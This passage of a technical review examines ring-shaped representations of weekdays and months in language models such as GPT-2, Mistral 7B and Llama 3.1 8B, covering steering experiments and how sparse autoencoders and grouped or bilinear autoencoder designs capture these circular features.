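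Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test of irreducibility, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any straight line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

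The weekdays in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 47.5%. Seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score about 2 bits and 29%, so the real ring is much messier than an ideal one. Even so, the weekdays ranked 9th among 1,000 candidate features on a combined score, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th.

### Finding the rings with sparse autoencoders

The candidates came from SAEs. Each SAE latent has one decoder direction, so an SAE tends to cover a ring with several latents that have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for groups of similar directions.

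For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 decoder directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They then rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye. The three most interesting formed rings, with the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. The weekday and month rings appeared in the second and third components. The first component represents intensity, which also sets the radius of the ring, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

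Engels and colleagues used a simpler method for Mistral 7B because its SAE had 65,536 latents. They linked each decoder direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 and again found weekdays and months, but no other obvious irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are hard to recognise.

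The Mistral rings also contained words other than the names of days and months. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and those for "winter" between December and January.

### Olah's two criteria and midnight on Tuesday

An earlier version of this work led Chris Olah to clarify what a "linear" representation is, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The word had covered two separate claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim more important and gives two criteria for it:

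- **Composition as addition:** the activation is the sum of the features that are present. This works if each feature occupies directions that are orthogonal, or nearly so, to those of the others.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger feature is the same vector made longer.

A ring can meet both criteria. Scaling a point on the ring moves it along a ray from the centre, which changes the strength of its meaning but not the meaning itself. A change of meaning, such as from Monday to Tuesday, must therefore be a change of angle. Similarly, the amplitude of a two-dimensional element represents strength, and its phase represents meaning.

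The criteria don't settle whether a ring is one feature or seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. Olah suggests that continuity would favour a single feature, and gives the example of "midnight on Tuesday". If a model represents this phrase between Tuesday and Wednesday, there is probably something continuous between the two days.

### Why text produces rings

Language statistics may be enough to produce a ring. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry in word embedding models, and their predictions also match large language models.

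A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the association between two months is 3 for a month with itself, 2 for neighbouring months, 1 for months two apart, and 0 for all others. Number the months j = 1 to 12 and give each the value cos(30°j). Replacing each value by the sum of all the values, weighted by these associations, gives

3 cos(30°j) + 2[cos(30°(j−1)) + cos(30°(j+1))] + [cos(30°(j−2)) + cos(30°(j+2))] = 7.46 cos(30°j)

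The wave keeps its shape and grows by a factor of 7.46. The sine wave grows by the same factor. Waves with other numbers of cycles per year have their own factors:

| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 9 | 7.46 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |

An embedding with few dimensions keeps the patterns with the largest factors. The pattern with zero cycles has the same value for every month, so it doesn't distinguish them. The cosine and sine patterns with one cycle have the next largest factor. They place month j at (cos 30°j, sin 30°j), so the twelve months form a ring.

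Waves with two cycles come next, so a model with more dimensions available would also bend the ring into them. The Anthropic note makes the related point that dimensions which look like noise around a clean ring may help the model tell neighbouring values apart.

Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months, and the months still formed a ring at moderate embedding sizes. They explain this with a hidden variable that controls how often words appear together. For months, this variable could be the season, since December and January would both still appear near words about snow.

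In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler system. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, ignoring word order, and trained an autoencoder to compress each list to 1,000 numbers. The learned vectors for the twelve months still formed a ring.

The word vectors have so little room that they have to overlap. Overlap usually causes errors, but it can help when two words often occur together. The vector for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so each helps to reconstruct the other when both words are present. When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

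The ring disappears when the autoencoder's compressed layer is large enough. As the layer grew, the months moved towards orthogonal directions, while Roman numerals still had an ordered structure. The ring therefore seems to be partly a way of storing correlated words in few dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues contrast this with rings that exist because a network's task requires the angle. They trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, with uncorrelated inputs. The network still learned sines and cosines. Keeping only those directions in its embeddings left its accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. The weekday ring in a language model could in principle be either kind, so it matters whether positions between days mean anything and whether the model calculates with the angle.

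### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested the ring by steering, which means replacing an activation with a chosen one and letting the model continue (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

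Moving along the curve changed the output gradually. From Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. A straight line between the same endpoints cuts across the inside of the ring, and along it probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The tests also covered months, letters of the alphabet and ages. In some of them, the combined probability of all unrelated tokens near the middle of the straight path rose above that of any single possible answer.

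Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs were from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 when steering along the ring and 0.93 when steering along straight lines. For months, the scores were 0.36 and 1.09.

Distances around the ring correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances. In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the ring fairly well, and much more closely than straight lines did.

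These results are good evidence that the ring at layer 28 affects the answer. They are weaker evidence that positions between two days have their own meaning, because a gradual shift of probability from Monday to Tuesday could also be a blend of two separate answers.

### Seven steps from an early layer

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but steered much earlier in the model. They used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the weekday token's activation around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

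Equal movements around the circle hardly changed the output near each weekday but changed it a lot between weekdays, so a full turn produced seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

They then measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters a late layer. Sensitivity was lowest in seven regions, one for each weekday, which stretched outwards along the line from the centre through that day. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at them.

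| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The left column supports the seven steps, at least in the two larger models. The right column bears on a further claim, that only the weekdays themselves are natural states. Gupta and colleagues take the seven regions as a sign of this because earlier studies found that activations a model produces naturally tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. The 12% difference in Llama is modest support for the claim, and GPT-2 XL shows practically no difference. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

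The steps could arise simply because a model has separate tokens for the seven days. Removing all weekday tokens from the output before measuring the change made the effect much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

### Why the layer matters

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an activation at layer 28 passes through only a few more before the model outputs probabilities. Suppose the model's score for Monday minus its score for Tuesday falls evenly from 4 to −4 along the arc from Monday to Tuesday. If these two days are the only options, the probability of Monday falls smoothly from 98% at the start to 88% a quarter of the way along and 50% halfway.

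Now suppose that many later layers together make the difference five times larger. A quarter of the way along, the probability of Monday is still above 99.9%. Almost all of the drop happens in a short stretch around the midpoint, so it looks like a step, even though the path around the ring is the same in both cases.

This example is simplified, but the measurements fit it. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and measured the result at successive layers, the contrast between the weekdays and the gaps between them grew with depth.

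They also repeated the comparison on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. As before, steering at layer 2 produced stepwise changes and steering at layer 28 produced smooth ones. However, the early intervention was on the weekday token in the question, while the late one was on the position where the model gives its answer. Comparing the two layers at the same token may be impossible, because steering the weekday token stops working by layer 22 and steering the answer position doesn't work before layer 18.

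The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Wurgaft and colleagues describe how an activation near the output becomes an answer, while Gupta and colleagues describe how the model processes a weekday it has just read. Smooth behaviour at layer 28 doesn't imply that earlier layers treat the ring as continuous.

### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

Engels and colleagues had already tried a version of the midnight test. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early" moved the activation for a weekday towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as evidence of a continuous ring, although their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require one.

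Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. The shifts went in the expected directions but were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle represented time, midnight at the end of Tuesday should be about halfway to Wednesday, which is roughly 26° from Tuesday when the days are evenly spaced. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

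The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Gupta and colleagues showed this using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model completes with an hour. Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring, from "early" to "late", changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the answer to Olah's question about midnight on Tuesday seems to be no for Llama.

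A position between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the day became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's spoke. At an even split between two days, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence comes mainly from days further apart.

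This result fits rather well with the idea that intensity is represented as scaling. Distance from the centre seems to represent how strongly a day is present, even though intermediate angles don't seem to represent anything.

In ordinary web text, the activations for each weekday are scattered widely enough that they appear to fill the gaps between days on the ring, mostly because context moves all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 32,799 excerpts that ended in a weekday. They replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters.

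A shared shift like this can distort an angle read from a single activation. A sideways shift of half the radius changes the apparent angle by about 27°, enough to put a weekday halfway to its neighbour.

The "weekend" tokens in Mistral are the clearest case of a representation between two days, but a model could represent a weekend without a continuous ring by adding the vectors for Saturday and Sunday. The average of those two vectors lies midway between them, at 90% of the ring's radius if the days are evenly spaced.

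The evidence so far favours seven separate states arranged in a ring, but the dispute isn't over. Weekdays have seven separate values, so they may be an unusually hard case for finding continuity, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing continuous concepts such as colour. True intermediate states might also lie off the fitted curve.

### Does the model calculate with the ring?

Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others.

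| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months as rings but does no better than guessing at arithmetic with them, so having the rings isn't enough to do the arithmetic. The larger models failed at the same sums written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

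To intervene, Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations of the day token to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these to the point

(cos(360° × α/7), sin(360° × α/7))

where α is the number of the day, starting from 0 for Monday. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). To change Monday into Thursday, they put the second point in the plane and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model relies on the plane, "Two days from Monday" should now give Saturday instead of Wednesday.

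In the early layers of both larger models, this worked almost as well as copying the whole layer from a prompt that contained the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

The plane from the SAE clusters worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score (logit) ended up 2.01 higher than the old one's, compared with 2.58 higher for the fitted plane. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect, which suggests that the SAE plane captures a more robust version of the ring.

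They also placed the activation at many other angles and distances from the centre, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This shows that the plane contains enough information to identify the day, but not that the model adds two days by changing the angle. A later layer could instead use the angle as a label and do the addition some other way.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by first calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, at the final token. They found the ring at the token for the starting month or day, but found no reliable ring for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

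Swapping parts of activations between prompts gave the most direct evidence. Copying the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain addition, tended to make it answer 14. Across the months prompts, this reverse swap produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and never produced the name of a month. Month questions with the same answer, such as those with sums of 3 and 15, still produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

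The model represents the sum as angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, rather than periods of 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. At layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

The model's mistakes are further evidence that it doesn't add months by turning an angle around a ring. If it did, passing December would be no harder than passing June. Feucht and colleagues asked about intervals of up to two years. The model was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it had to wrap round. For weekdays, the figures were 95% and 65%.

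These findings don't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day before the addition took place. Together with the steering results, they suggest that Llama has one ring for the day it reads and another for the day it is about to give, and adds ordinary numbers in between. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, so the ring could still be involved in that step.

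## How sparse autoencoders represent a circle

A standard SAE latent has one decoder direction and a nonnegative activation, so by itself it can represent only points on one ray from the origin. A ring of weekdays or months crosses many such rays. The number of latents an SAE needs to represent the ring depends on how many can be active at once and how small the error has to be.

### Covering a ring with rays

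Suppose N latents have evenly spaced directions in the plane of a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and only one latent can be active for each point. The error is largest at points midway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of π/N from each. The best coefficient there is cos(π/N), which leaves an error of length sin(π/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. One two-dimensional element spans the whole plane, so its error is zero everywhere.

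If two latents can be active together, three directions 120° apart are enough to represent the circle with zero error, because every point between two neighbouring directions is a sum of positive multiples of them. But the sum of the coefficients, which the usual sparsity penalty measures, can then be as high as 2, and adding more directions lowers this maximum.

| Latents | Worst error with one active | Largest coefficient sum with two active |
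|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both effects. Their covering theorem is about a feature that fills at least a patch of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If at most k directions can be active for each input, and k is less than d, then an error of ε requires at least

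N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is enough. For a ring with one active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a four-dimensional feature with one active latent the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. The theorem allows negative coefficients, so each direction also covers the opposite side of the ring. An error of 0.1 then takes 16 directions instead of 32, but the growth is the same.

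An extra direction can lower the absolute-value penalty even though the dictionary still spans the same plane, as the third picture at 45° did in the earlier example. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that adding any new direction within the plane lowers the average loss (half the squared error plus the penalty) if λ is not too large. The penalty can therefore favor splitting a ring among many latents even when two directions could reconstruct it. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and have no such penalty.

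### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a ring:

- **Compact capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the shape's subspace and represents every point on it. A ring needs two directions.
- **Shattering:** each latent is active on its own stretch of the shape, with little overlap.
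- **Dilution:** several redundant latents are active on each stretch, the sets overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Any of the three can give a low reconstruction error, so a low error isn't enough to determine which one an SAE has learned.

Compact capture is difficult with latents that can't be negative, because two of them can represent only the sector between their directions. This problem may be less severe for the rings in language models. The weekday ring in GPT-2 is closer to a cone, and three non-negative latents can represent a narrow cone if their directions surround it.

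Bhalla and colleagues first tested their scheme on artificial data made from 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they chose a few decoder directions that best fitted the shape and checked how much of it those latents reproduced.

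The shapes shattered when few latents were active and were diluted when many were. Capture was best at around four active latents. This is puzzling because a circle needs two directions and a torus four, so four shapes need about ten directions on average. The latents formed the clearest groups when 8 to 16 were active, which fits the definition of compact capture better.

### What SAEs do in Llama

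Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The concepts they studied included weekdays, years, colours, ages and temperatures.

Averaged over concepts and SAE types, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving as latents were added well beyond the shape's number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. This measurement rules out compact capture, but it can't distinguish dilution from shattering, because an SAE with one latent for each day of the week would also use seven latents for a two-dimensional ring. The stronger evidence for dilution is that some latents in a group tended to be active together while others excluded one another.

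Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the ring of weekdays and marked the most active latent at each point. Different latents were most active near different days, and the shapes of their regions depended on the type of SAE. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade.

Individual latents differed between SAEs, but the overall arrangement of points on a given manifold was much more consistent. Groups of latents therefore seem more reliable to study than individual latents.

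### Recovering the groups

To find such groups without knowing the concepts in advance, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1), and fit the Ising model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether latents i and j tend to be active together, after accounting for all the other latents. Compact capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. A latent for Monday and one for Tuesday may never be active on the same token, but a strong negative coupling still links them. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign.

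Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when another is) separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate them. But Engels and colleagues found weekday and month rings by clustering on cosine similarity between decoder directions, so a test on nine latents is too small to dismiss that measure.

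On a full SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues do not name a weekday group. They regard grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the couplings less distinct.

### Groups of directions behind one gate

Dalili and Mahdavi instead build the groups into the autoencoder. Their design, SASA, divides its latents into K groups of r. For an activation h, group k computes a list of r numbers,

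pₖ = Eₖ h

which can be positive or negative. A gate keeps the s groups whose lists have the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction is the sum of Dₖ pₖ over the groups that remain, where Dₖ holds the r decoder directions of group k.

With r = 2, each group would be a two-dimensional element, and the length and angle of pₖ would be its amplitude and phase. The gate uses only the amplitude. Suppose one group gives (0.6, 0.8), another gives (0.9, 0), and s is 1. SASA keeps the first group because its length is 1 and the second's is 0.9, while a TopK SAE with one active latent would keep the latent with value 0.9. The gate doesn't shrink the amplitude, unlike the joint penalty in Cadieu and Olshausen's model.

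Dalili and Mahdavi actually use wider groups, with r = 6 for GPT-2 small and r = 8 for Mistral 7B. Each model has 4,096 groups, of which 20 are active per token in GPT-2 and 10 in Mistral. A penalty on rank then lets each group use fewer dimensions than it has available. The objective is

mean ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The matrix DₖEₖ maps an activation to the group's contribution, and the last term adds up its singular values, which are the gains of this map along perpendicular directions. A group that needs only a plane can lower the penalty by reducing its other gains to zero.

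Training adjusts a group's rank only partly to the dimension of the feature it represents, so the rank is a poor guide to the dimension of a simple concept. On synthetic data with groups of width 10, groups that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. For eight-dimensional features, the rank with the penalty was 7.9.

In theory, SASA should not split a feature. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a single feature is spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution sends almost every input to one group, whose subspace exactly matches the feature's. The group must be at least as wide as the feature, and the rank penalty must not be too strong. The proof doesn't extend to sums of several features, which is what a language model's activations are thought to be.

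### The month ring in Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They selected latents and groups that were active on at least 20% of occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. This left 77 SAE latents and 8 SASA groups. For each point on the month ring, they then found the latent or group that contributed most in that direction.

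Twelve latents were dominant somewhere on the SAE's ring, and together they accounted for 28% of the selected latents' activity on month names. In SASA, two groups were dominant and accounted for 67% of the selected groups' activity. The larger group's average outputs for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

One SASA gate can therefore select the whole ring, which a latent with a single direction can't do. But comparing the number of groups with the number of latents overstates the difference, because each group contains eight directions. The 8 groups have 64 directions, not far below the SAE's 77, and the two dominant groups have 16, more than the SAE's 12. SASA appears to organise the directions differently rather than use far fewer of them.

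Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on the groups, using prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday group's subspace at the first "Monday" reduced the total probability of weekday names at the end from 90.0% to 45.2%, and the same test for months reduced the probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. In prompts with an unrelated noun in place of the day or month, adding the group's average vector at double strength raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1% and of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%.

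These interventions show that the group's amplitude affects whether the model names a month, but they don't test whether changing the phase, by rotating the vector within the group, changes which month the model names.

A group can also hold more than one ring. In GPT-2, a single group of width 6 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. Such a group has no single phase, and its coordinates need interpretation. Dalili and Mahdavi's circular plot of the months is weak evidence that the group learned a ring, because they obtained it only by fitting a projection to the calendar order.

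### Absorption and the cost in reconstruction

Splitting can make individual latents misleading. In absorption, the main latent for a feature activates weakly or not at all on some inputs because another latent represents the feature there. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a latent for snakes already encodes the first letter.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, including weekdays and months. They trained all the models in the table on GPT-2, each with 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active numbers per token. BatchTopK chooses the largest latents across a whole batch, and Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents. The prediction score is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, and 0% if it does no better than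 with the activations set to zero.

| Model | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Accuracy of written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA's family absorption is half that of the best alternative, but its shortfall in prediction is three to four times as large. Its groups are also slightly harder to describe in words, perhaps because one group covers several related meanings.

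SASA's advantage depends on the settings. With 60 active numbers, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA (9.1% compared with 10.7%). With twice as many directions and 240 active numbers, SASA's family absorption was almost the same as TopK's (58.1% compared with 58.6%). The family test treats each group as one unit, so each SASA unit has six directions, while each SAE unit has one.

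Group width matters a great deal for a design based on planes, because most of SASA's advantage on concept families came from groups wider than a plane. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the width from 6 dimensions to 2, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, only slightly below Matryoshka's 46.4%. First-letter absorption rose less, from 11.3% to 13.9%.

Another test measured whether the latents that detect a family also identify its members, for instance which weekday a token names. One SASA group gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for up to six BatchTopK latents. With up to 24 directions each, accuracy was 94.8% for SASA and 86.7% for BatchTopK. Ordinary latents thus contain much of the same information, but more of them are needed to recover it.

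On Mistral, SASA had better reconstruction than the published SAE (a prediction score of 95.1% compared with 94.1%) and less first-letter absorption (25.9% compared with 66.1%). This comparison is less controlled because the SAE had twice as many directions and more than three times as many active numbers.

### Other autoencoders with planes and products

Fel and colleagues developed three related designs and tested them on vision models. The first keeps the groups with the greatest length, much like SASA. The second also makes the directions within each group orthonormal, so a pair at constant amplitude would trace a circle instead of an ellipse. The third soft-thresholds every group, as described earlier for pairs.

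On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, the three designs reproduced 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The test suits grouped designs, because the data match their assumptions and the score measures how well one unit represents each shape. A single direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly filled circle.

Fel and colleagues found that the known curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 all read from one continuous manifold. The neurons had looked like separate detectors, much as tiled SAE latents do.

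Bilinear autoencoders use products instead of a gate on groups. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe latents that multiply two linear responses to the same activation, so they resemble a gated autoencoder that receives one input twice. A single latent of this kind responds strongly in cone-like regions on opposite sides of the origin. In the later version by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a composite latent is a weighted sum of squared responses:

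z = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼ·x)²

For two perpendicular unit vectors with equal weights, z is u² + v², the energy in Adelson and Bergen's model. Because z is constant around a ring, one latent can detect all twelve months, but its value doesn't distinguish between them. The angle of the activation within the plane of v₁ and v₂ indicates the month, and the latent's weights identify that plane.

The autoencoder reconstructs x xᵀ, the products of all pairs of coordinates of the activation x, instead of x itself. An activation and its exact negative give the same products, so the code loses the overall sign. January and July may be opposite each other on the month ring, but if their full activations share other components, they are not exact negatives and their products differ.

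Dooms and colleagues trained these models on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. Composite latents had lower reconstruction error than latents with a single squared response. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, although many latents were essentially one-dimensional. Individual latents agreed by 15% to 50% across models with different sparsity penalties. The subspaces they spanned together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The examples include years and references to the United States, but no ring of weekdays or months. They leave causal tests to future work.

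### The case for one latent per day

The covering theorem applies only to a feature that fills a continuous patch of directions, so it does not apply to seven separate days. If each day is one point on the ring, seven latents with one active at a time reconstruct all of them exactly. A plane needs only two dictionary directions instead of seven, but its code is less sparse because each token uses two active numbers instead of one.

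Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs, but the seven states they found in Llama 3.1 8B suit a code with one latent per day. A single latent could also represent uncertainty about its day, through a lower activation along the direction from the circle's center to that day. A phase could take values between Monday and Tuesday, but those values may not be useful to the model.

Even then, seven latents would not be perfect, because each day's activations still had a scatter of 0.23 of the ring's radius after the shared effect of context was removed. If the scatter is equal in all directions within the plane, its sideways component is about 0.16 of the radius, and a latent that points straight at the day can't reproduce that component. Whether this matters depends on whether the scatter carries information or is noise.

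With one latent per day, the list of activations also leaves out the order of the days, as with the edge elements at columns 5 and 8, but the decoder directions preserve it. On an evenly spaced ring, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, those for days two apart −0.22, and those for days three apart −0.90, so comparing the directions is enough to rebuild the ring.

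A stronger objection is that the SAEs in these studies didn't learn one clean latent per month. Mistral's SAE had 77 latents that met the criteria for months, and the twelve dominant ones carried little more than a quarter of the activity. Some of the others may represent useful context, such as whether a month appears in a date, but Dalili and Mahdavi don't separate these out. An SAE with one clean latent per month would be easy to use without any planes. Colours and temperatures vary continuously, so even a tidy code for them would need enough latents to cover the whole range.

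## What carries over from natural movies to weekdays and months

The equation for a moving edge also fits a weekday. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and give day k the phase φₖ = 2πk/7, or 51.4° per day. If dᴿ and dᴵ are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, the weekday adds

a (cos φₖ dᴿ + sin φₖ dᴵ)

to the activation. The amplitude a represents how strongly a weekday is present, and the phase represents which one it is. "Three days later" is a turn of 3 × 51.4° = 154.3° from any starting day.

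| Day | Phase | Coordinates at amplitude 1 | After a turn of 154.3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | Thursday |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | Friday |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | Saturday |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | Sunday |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | Monday |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | Tuesday |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | Wednesday |

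Counting past Sunday needs no special rule because angles wrap around at 360°, as in 205.7° + 154.3° = 360°. Each month is a 30° step, so moving three months ahead is a quarter turn. This models how activations represent a day, but not how a language model counts days. Llama 3.1 8B seems to count them mostly with ordinary addition.

### The parts that transfer

For a whole activation h, the model is

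h = b + Σᵢ aᵢ (cos φᵢ dᵢᴿ + sin φᵢ dᵢᴵ) + noise

where b is a constant vector of the kind SAEs normally include. Tokens replace frames and the coordinates of the activation replace pixels. None of the algebra for two-dimensional elements depends on the data being images, so the planar decoder transfers without change.

The sparsity penalty on amplitude also carries over. Most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays, so the weekday amplitude should usually be zero. When a day is present, the penalty on amplitude is the same for all seven days, whereas separate penalties on the two coordinates would add up to more for some days than others.

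Fel and colleagues reach a similar penalty without any reference to video. They assume that each group of directions is active with a small probability q, and that its coordinates are then spread evenly over a ball. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable code minimises half the squared error plus a fixed cost for every active group:

λ = σ² log[(1 − q)/q × volume of the ball]

For a pair, the ball is a disc. If its radius is 1, the penalty is 5.7σ² for an element active on 1% of tokens and 8.1σ² for one active on 0.1%. The penalty doesn't depend on the phase.

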